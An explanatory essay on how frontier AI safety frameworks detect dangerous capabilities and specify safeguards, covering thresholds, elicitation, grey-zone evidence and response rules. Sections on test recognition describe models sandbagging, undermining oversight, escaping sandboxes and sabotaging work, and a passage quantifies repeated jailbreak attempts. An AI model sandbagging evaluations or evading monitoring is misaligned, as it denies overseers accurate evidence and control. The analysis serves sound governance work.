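# Detection and response in capability-triggered AI safety policies, and why they are hard to design together

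## What are the two halves of a capability-triggered safety policy?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes its plan for catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a chatbot coaching a terrorist through making a biological weapon, or a system breaking into well-defended computer networks with little human help. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents rely on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they are not. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make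 up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

A capability-triggered safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of a dangerous capability described in the policy. The first half of the policy, the detection protocol, consists of the tests, schedule and rules of evidence the developer uses to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The second half, the response protocol, consists of the actions the developer must take once a model has reached the threshold, or once the developer can no longer rule that out.

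### Why developers tied safeguards to capabilities

A developer could have promised strong safeguards from a certain date, or for every model above a certain size. Both rules would be easier to check than a rule about what a model can do, but neither follows the danger very closely. In 2023 and 2024, informed people disagreed widely about when dangerous capabilities would arrive, if ever, so any date would have seemed dangerously late to some of them and unnecessary to others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and a rule about size at initial training would miss those.

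The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the original case for a capability trigger in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* argued that people who fear AI and people who think it too early to worry could both accept the same rule, because development would halt only if dangerous capabilities appeared. Much of this argument depends on a condition that METR added in parentheses: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

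A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained how people can support a capability-triggered commitment without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon will expect the commitment to produce real safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never will expect it to require little more than running some tests. The commitment also saves companies the expense of heavy safeguards on harmless models. A company that forecasts a dangerous capability in a given number of years also knows roughly when its security and misuse teams have to be ready.

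Both documents described weaknesses in this approach. METR worried that no one would manage to build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones continued. The Carnegie primer said that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many minor incidents. Neither document presented voluntary promises as enough in the long run.

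### METR's five components

METR proposed that a good policy should cover five topics. Four fit fairly naturally into the two halves, and one fits in neither. "Scaling" here means building ever more capable models.

| Component | What the developer has to settle | Half |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe | Detection |
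| Protections | Which protective measures it needs in order to contain catastrophic risk | Response |
| Evaluation | How it will promptly catch early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit | Detection |
| Response | Whether it is ready to pause, and to treat a dangerous model with enough caution, if protections cannot improve quickly | Response |
| Accountability | How it will make sure that it keeps its promises, and how others can verify this | Both |

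The fourth component contains what people usually call a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards exist.

The division is less clean than it looks in the table. Limits are listed under detection because the tests check whether a model has reached them. But METR described a responsible scaling policy as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its *current* protective measures. By that description, a developer can't set a limit by studying the model alone. A company with excellent security could allow a more capable model to exist than a company with poor security, and its limit would change as its protections improved.

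### One threshold from end to end

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* is a convenient example because it assigns nearly every step to somebody. It took effect in May 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced it. Its best-known threshold concerns models that could help novices get weapons of mass destruction, and biological weapons are the most discussed case.

According to METR, a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon and might cause a pandemic. Few people have that expertise, and only a tiny fraction of them would want to use it this way. A model that could act as an expert adviser, looking at photographs of the work and diagnosing what went wrong, would give that expertise to anyone with access. The severity of the threat depends partly on factors outside the model. The Carnegie primer notes that tight enough restrictions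 on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could make the weapons infeasible to produce even with good advice.

Anthropic turned the threat into a capability threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. Other developers set similar but not identical thresholds. In one wording collected in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The Carnegie primer gave rough numbers for its own version, which describes an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a better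 than 10 percent chance of success. Company policies mostly avoid such figures, so the people applying them must use a lot of judgment to interpret words like "significantly" and "meaningful".

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment of a model once it showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Compute and elapsed time therefore determined when to test but did not trigger safeguards. In the full assessment, staff had to map the ways an attacker might use the model, run experiments, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. They also had to take elicitation seriously, which meant using prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. For this they tested versions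 without the usual safety training, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it, and an attacker might get round the refusal.

Staff then wrote a report on the findings, arguing that the model was still far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. Their decision is called the determination, which is the formal judgement, based on the test results, of whether a model counts as having reached a threshold. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below CBRN-3, it had to act as though the model had reached that threshold.

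If Anthropic determined that a model had reached the capability threshold, or could not rule it out, it had to apply two sets of safeguards, together called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). For deployment, it had to use several layers of defence against misuse, hire or assign people to attack them, and quickly fix any jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules). For security, it had to protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Anthropic expected this level of security to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. A second report then went to the same two people, who decided whether the safeguards met the standard.

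If the safeguards were missing, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or substituting a weaker model in the dangerous domain. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model of comparable or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought the harsher steps would rarely be necessary.

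Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the earlier version's threshold for chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential, in nearly the same wording. But the company now says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has reached the threshold, or which safeguards will be sufficient.

### The determination joins the halves

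The steps before the determination in this sequence provide evidence, and the steps after it are the company's obligations. A test score does not require a company to do anything until someone declares that the score, along with the rest of the evidence, counts as reaching the threshold.

OpenAI made such a declaration on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it believed its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower of the company's two levels, High, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model at Critical also needs them during development.

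Under Anthropic's rule, a model could count as over the threshold simply because the evidence had become too ambiguous to clear it, so the determination was not a measurement. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned that there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk. This is the grey zone, the range of evidence in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

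The questions "is the capability there?" and "what must now be done?" need separate answers, but they are easy to confuse because one decision connects the two halves of the policy.

The two halves require different evidence. To find out whether a model can coach a novice, a company has to test the model at its strongest, which is why Anthropic tested versions without their safety training. Whether the safeguards are good enough depends on the whole deployed system and the people attacking it, so that test leaves the safeguards on and has skilled attackers try to get past them. Even an excellent capability test doesn't show whether the filters work.

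A developer can also know clearly what a model is capable of and still not know what action its policy requires. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described the capability levels it would look for and a range of possible mitigations, but, as the Carnegie primer pointed out, it did not specify which mitigations went with which levels. The company would decide case by case. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's 2025 policy. It credits the new text with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance the safeguards must give, so that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The same finding may also call for different actions at different companies. A developer that keeps its weights private can put filters around a dangerous model, but one that publishes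 the weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them.

Good safeguards don't make up for a bad test either. A company might have strong filters and excellent security ready but fail to switch them on because its test missed the capability. Or the test might flag every new model, so the company pays for safeguards it doesn't need and its staff learn to take the warnings less seriously.

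### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, the same month as METR's proposal, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay within them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, so not all were if-then policies in the full sense. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

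Lawmakers have also adopted the idea. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use, and to comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

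The companies that pioneered these policies have been revising them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which dates mostly from 2023.

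### Each half sets requirements for the other

Suppose a company needs nine months to build the safeguards for a model that can help a novice make a weapon. This is the lead time, the time needed to put a response in place. If the company starts only when a test shows that the model already has the capability, the safeguards will be nine months late, and until then the company must either hold the model back or run the risk. To avoid this, developers can set an alert threshold, a test score below the capability threshold that gives warning before a model gets there. The distance between the two thresholds is the warning margin. How wide it should be depends on how long the response takes, which developers can't learn by working on the test.

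The right margin also depends on the response. A wide margin produces more alarms about models that turn out to be harmless, which a company can tolerate if the response causes little disruption. If the response is a long pause, every doubtful alarm is disruptive, and the people who judge the evidence know it. Version 2.2 already linked the two in a small way. When a model was found to be just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

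The claim to test is that each half sets requirements for the other, so a developer cannot perfect the detection protocol before designing the response, or the reverse. The claim would be false if safeguards were cheap and quick enough to put on every model, or if tests were so accurate, and gave such early warning, that developers never had to act on an uncertain result.

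## How does a developer find out that a model has crossed a threshold?

A developer cannot directly test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, so its staff rely on evidence they can collect safely. They start with a threat model, which describes how the harm might come about, and define a capability threshold to fit it. They then choose something measurable to stand in for the capability and test the model on it with thorough elicitation. If the score reaches an alert threshold, or if the model has improved enough since the last round of testing, they carry out a fuller assessment. Someone senior then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

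Mistakes can happen at any stage. Some make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so a developer can't correct for them just by being a little stricter at every stage.

### From a threat to a threshold

A threat model sets out who might cause the harm, by what route, and which part of the work they would need help with. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to map the most likely and most damaging of these combinations for each threshold. It also had to argue that it had not overlooked any threat that posed substantial risk. This is hard to argue, because the gaps will tend to be threats that nobody in the company has thought of.

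How a test should be designed depends largely on which part of the work attackers can't do alone. If novices fail at biology mainly because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong, quizzing a model on pathogen names measures the wrong skill.

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Holden Karnofsky tried to supply some of the missing reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He had helped METR develop its 2023 proposal, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He calls a threshold a tripwire and gives five criteria for a good one.

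A tripwire capability should belong to a plausible threat model, in which an AI with that capability would add to the risks society already faces. The potential damage should also be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, after allowing for the countermeasures people would take once they saw the capability. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, since banks could respond to early incidents with better fraud detection before the losses grew very large. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some humans already have, and asked what would happen if many users could run copies of such an expert.

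A threshold should meet two more criteria. Its description should be specific enough to guide the design of a very hard test, and the safeguards it triggers should be difficult to put in place. If a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without needing a threshold. The second criterion means that a developer needs some idea of the response before it can decide what to look for.

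Karnofsky listed six candidates. The first, advice to non-experts on chemical and biological weapons, seems to do well on all five criteria. The others are help for state weapons programmes, cheaper persuasion, two cyber capabilities and the automation of AI research. He offered the list as a sketch and noted that no in-depth public threat model yet existed for any of them.

A capability can meet the criteria and still be hard to define precisely. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. An earlier wording left it unclear whether "doubling" referred to progress itself or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant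 progress. In July, it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools sped research up but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Before these revisions, two people who agreed on everything a model could do might still have disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches one of the levels when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. A developer can confirm this only after it has happened, so any warning has to come from an earlier sign.

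### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is there

A threshold like CBRN-3, Anthropic's level for models that can help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction, is defined by a model's effect on the world. To test for it, staff need a proxy they can score, such as the model's answers to questions about laboratory work.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used software engineering tasks as a stand-in for its two thresholds for automated AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model could complete them, Anthropic had to begin testing for the full threshold and aim to have its stronger security measures in place or nearly so, but it did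 not conclude that the model could replace a researcher.

A system that can do a researcher's whole job can presumably do a few hours of programming, so failing at the programming is evidence that a system can't do the job. But a system might do the programming well and still be very bad at the job as a whole.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. It runs an easy test that a model with the capability would pass 99 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the model has the capability after each result:

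- If the model fails: (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 0.6 percent.
- If the model passes: (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 12 percent.

A failure would settle the matter for most purposes. A pass takes that reassurance away and leaves the developer about where it started.

The tests in the early company policies were mostly much easier than the tasks that would make a model dangerous. For example, they checked whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons, not whether it could coach an amateur through making one. Karnofsky thought such tests were practical for the models of 2024, because models that did badly on them were clearly far from the threshold. He expected better models to pass them, at which point the results would neither provide reassurance nor clearly indicate danger.

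His remedy was the limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For the biological threshold, it might require the model to walk an amateur all the way through a harmless task that is as difficult as producing a weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so staff would rarely want to run it, but they could design cheaper tests around it. If they can argue that passing a cheaper test is necessary for passing the limit eval, a model that fails the cheaper test would probably fail the limit eval too.

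Even if a model passes the limit eval, that would not prove it has the capability, since a controlled test is different from a real attack. Karnofsky argues that the developer would then have no practical way left to find out, so it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly, even if the safeguards are costly. On this account, a model reaches the trigger when the developer can no longer show that the capability is absent.

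### Getting the most out of the model

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to help it succeed, which is called elicitation. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff had to test versions of the model without safety training and consider the resources a realistic attacker would have, including expert prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to leave a margin for techniques that a moderately resourced group might pick up in the months after the test.

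Testers can't easily tell when they have put enough effort into eliciting a model's capabilities. They have weeks, while the people trying to misuse a released model have much longer and may outnumber them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doubts that outsiders will work much harder at that than it does. For AI research, it may also look at how much its own work has sped up.

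There is some direct evidence that tests have fallen short. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques that ordinary users could apply. These included sampling many answers and keeping the best (best-of-N) and asking the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically. It believed the risk that it had substantially understated its models' capabilities was low, though this was its assessment of its own tests.

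Weak elicitation makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose that, in the earlier example, poor prompting reduces the pass rate to 70 percent for models that have the capability and 50 percent for models that lack it. If a model fails the test, the estimated chance that it has the capability now falls from 10 percent to only about 6 percent, compared with less than 1 percent when the test was run well.

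More testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late because teams were refining their elicitation. The company found that the short interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones, and extended it to six months. According to the changelog for Anthropic's current policy, the first policy also specified that staff should use 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from attackers. An auditor could easily check whether the company had met the 1 percent figure, though that figure may have been too low or too high. The new requirement sets the right goal, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the company has met it.

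### From an alert to a determination

Thorough elicitation takes a lot of work, so developers use signals that are easier to obtain to decide when a full round is due. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different rules for this.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a fuller assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute or after six months. Anthropic measured the gain in effective compute with automated tests in risky domains. It used calendar time for the other trigger because it could not measure how much new elicitation methods added to a model's ability. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. Ideally, staff would finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If they could not show that a model was below one threshold, they also had to check that it had not reached the next one up.

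Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds and assesses each new frontier model against the company's capability levels before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. After each round of further training, staff review the model's size, provenance and scores on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

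The full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations" built around specific threats. Crossing an alert threshold means that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company sets this threshold, which can take account of expert judgement and other information as well as test scores. Staff can test more often or move the threshold if progress is so fast that the warning margin no longer seems adequate.

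When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards. If the risk still looks acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by changing the threshold instead of adding safeguards. An outsider who saw only the new threshold would struggle to tell whether the change was justified.

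OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly used automated tests to flag a model, then "deep dives" such as expert attacks or laboratory studies to check the result.

The newest version on Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic's fourfold and six-month triggers no longer apply. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It has 30 days to do the same after judging that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models.

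| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | The three-to-six-month schedule, or a significantly more capable model | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version |
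| How staff look ahead | Informal forecasts of results in the next round | Plans in each Risk Report for monitoring the risk | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |
| What they have to establish | That the model is unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances | How much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the model has crossed a threshold | How close the model is to a critical level, and what risk it poses |
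| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic's newer rules also cover powerful models that it has not released. But their standard, "significantly more capable", leaves more to judgement than the earlier one, a fourfold gain. The company had already stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, because such tests might miss new risks or give warnings too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

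Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become more of a judgement call. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Google DeepMind similarly expects its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

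### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation assumes that a model will do its best if testers set it up properly, but a model that can tell it is being tested might not. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness," and there is evidence that training can increase it. In an experimental OpenAI training run, its rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

This result doesn't show that the model held anything back, because a model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it. Students, for example, usually try harder when they know they are being tested. The danger for a detection protocol is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging as an area for research, one step below the risks for which it set thresholds.

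A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users, a model that recognises the test can behave well, so the result means little. A capability test is harder to distort because a model can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have, so a pass is still good evidence of that skill. A failure is less trustworthy because the model could be withholding the skill, and developers depend on failures to rule a capability out. Fine-tuning the model on the task might bring out some of the withheld ability, but a developer would have trouble confirming that it had brought out all of it.

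Anthropic and Google DeepMind both account in their current policies for the possibility that a model could undermine the tests or oversight applied to it. Anthropic declines to guarantee safety from misaligned models, partly because AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also anticipates that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, in which case people would have to treat the evidence as suspect. Google DeepMind has a separate capability level for models that can discover relevant details of their situation and get round basic oversight. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so the company does not have to prove that it could.

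### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also fail because it is too short or too easy for the model being tested. METR's work on time horizons illustrates this problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work and the highest is more than six working weeks. Since all three describe the same model, the difference must come from the measurement. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. If it completes nearly everything they have, the estimate depends on a few failures, and on decisions about how to count them or how to extend the curve beyond the longest task. Small changes in those decisions can change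 the estimate greatly.

If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below it on one reading and far above it on the other two. The readings are good evidence that the model can do long tasks, but they would be nearly useless for deciding whether it had crossed that threshold. Longer tasks would help, but people would have to spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

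Biology tests have run into a similar limit, as Karnofsky expected. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but it does not think the passes are a strong argument that the risk is high either.

### Do high scores mean real harm?

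A model that answers every question about laboratory work correctly might still be of little use to a beginner, who may ask the wrong questions, misunderstand the answers or mishandle the sample. The obvious test is to put beginners in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, published as a preprint in February 2026.

In the trial of 153 novices, 5.2 percent of those working with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those working without it. On individual tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

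The people with AI did slightly worse overall, but this is weak reassurance because the groups differed by only one success. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. The estimate for individual tasks leans the other way and is also very uncertain. It ranges from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed at a task to making them more than two and a half times as likely to. Someone applying Anthropic's threshold could reasonably conclude that AI does not "significantly help" at the low end of that range and that it does at the high end.

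The trial weakens the inference from test scores to danger. If passing a written test were enough to make a model a useful coach, we would expect the people with AI to have had a clearer advantage. But the trial doesn't show that the advantage is zero, and the volunteers weren't much like the people in the threat model, who might be far more determined and have months to keep trying.

A larger trial would narrow the range. But by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 5 to 10 percent. That is more than five times as many participants as this trial had.

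Trials of this sort are also slow enough that, as Anthropic notes, more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial showed that an older model gave novices a lot of help, there would be good reason to worry about its successors too, but if it showed no help, the successors would still need their own trial. A developer therefore can't expect to clear its newest model this way, even with plenty of money for experiments.

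### The grey zone

These results help explain how a model ends up in the grey zone. It enters when it passes tests that would have reassured the developer if it had failed them, and it stays because the evidence needed to demonstrate danger is slow and expensive to collect and may be ambiguous.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from February 2026, treats the grey zone as one of the main things the original policies got wrong. Karnofsky, who had led the work on Anthropic's new policy, wrote that the early vision overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about risk. It assumed that a model would cross something like a single line, early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk on the public but with evidence strong enough to give a campaign for worldwide action a realistic chance. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect one event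 to meet both conditions.

Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's decision to activate its stronger safeguards in May 2025, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high "potentially vast", and he expects developers to spend a long time in it.

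He said part of this effort was a randomised controlled trial whose results were "forthcoming". On the same day, Anthropic linked to the 153-person trial in its announcement. This is most likely the trial he meant, although neither text identifies it as such. If so, the results are now public. They fit his description of the evidence fairly well.

Karnofsky isn't neutral, since he uses the grey zone to argue that Anthropic was right to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic's announcement makes much the same case, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent support for each other. The trial's wide range gives his view some support that doesn't depend on his judgement, but the trial covers only one domain. Cybersecurity may be easier to assess, since testers can let a model attack software on an isolated network and watch what happens, without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to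 grow. OpenAI determined that Astra had met its Critical threshold, which suggests that developers can sometimes reach a positive finding.

How much the grey zone matters also depends on who has the burden of proof. Version 2.2 put it on Anthropic, so an inconclusive result was enough to require stronger safeguards. Governments and rival companies were not bound by that rule and could ask for evidence that the danger was real. Anthropic found that inconclusive results made a weak case when it wanted them to act.

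## What must the response settle, and why is it hard to write in advance?

An inconclusive test can trigger a response, so a developer has to plan for a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The plan must specify which safeguards the developer will use, at which stage of the model's life they have to work, and how long staff have to build them. It also needs a test of whether the safeguards are good enough and a rule for what happens if they aren't ready.

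A company could cover all of this by promising "appropriate safeguards before release", but that promise would be too vague for engineers to build from or outsiders to check.

### What the response protocol has to fix

The right stage for a safeguard depends on the threat. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security has to start during training. Filters against misuse can usually wait until release, since outsiders don't have access before then. A misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, can do damage as soon as it has tools and a network connection, which may be months before release.

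Developers usually also tie the deadline to a stage, such as release. Nobody then knows how long staff will have, and they will have less time if models improve faster than the company expected. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff start working on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's staff first list the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each one, staff choose safeguards, a measure of how well they work, and a pass mark. To show that the safeguards work against malicious users, staff can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that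 only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, they might argue that it can't carry out the harm on its own, or that overseers would stop it.

A pass mark for one safeguard can be misleading if it is set without considering the others. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of an attacker's attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With the same filter, the chance falls to about 5 percent if the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account. And if someone finds a jailbreak that works every time, the 99 percent figure is no longer a useful guide to the risk.

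OpenAI's staff put their evidence into a Safeguards Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for more testing, or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

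A response protocol may also have to settle whether a competitor's behaviour can change the requirements. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, because strong safeguards on one model do less good when attackers can use another. It must first rigorously confirm this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition should prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets no fixed minimum, so a company could meet it by being slightly more protective than a competitor with very poor safeguards.

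### Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High and Critical

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's High level respond to much the same danger in biology, a model that helps novices make a weapon. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do all the engineering without people.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 (version 2.2) | OpenAI's High | OpenAI's Critical |
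|---|---|---|---|
| When misuse safeguards must work | Before deployment | Before external deployment | During development as well |
| Protection of the weights | Against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes targeting the company | A "High" security standard, which applies during development too | The framework leaves the standard open |
| Who decides whether it is enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The same people |
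| If the safeguards aren't ready | Equivalent interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause comparable training until security is ready | No deployment until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |

OpenAI's High rules also vary by domain. In cybersecurity, a High model needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to attack networks and act for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and monitoring that the company uses to control every other risk. For models that speed up AI research, High requires only stronger security. OpenAI treats this level partly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments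 that Critical will require.

The Critical rule is stricter about timing but much less detailed. In all three domains, it requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company hadn't yet worked out its response at this level. Requiring a halt is reasonable when a company doesn't know what safeguards it will need, because it keeps staff from continuing without a plan. But it also postpones the hardest part of writing the policy until a model is close to the threshold, when every week spent on the standard may delay development.

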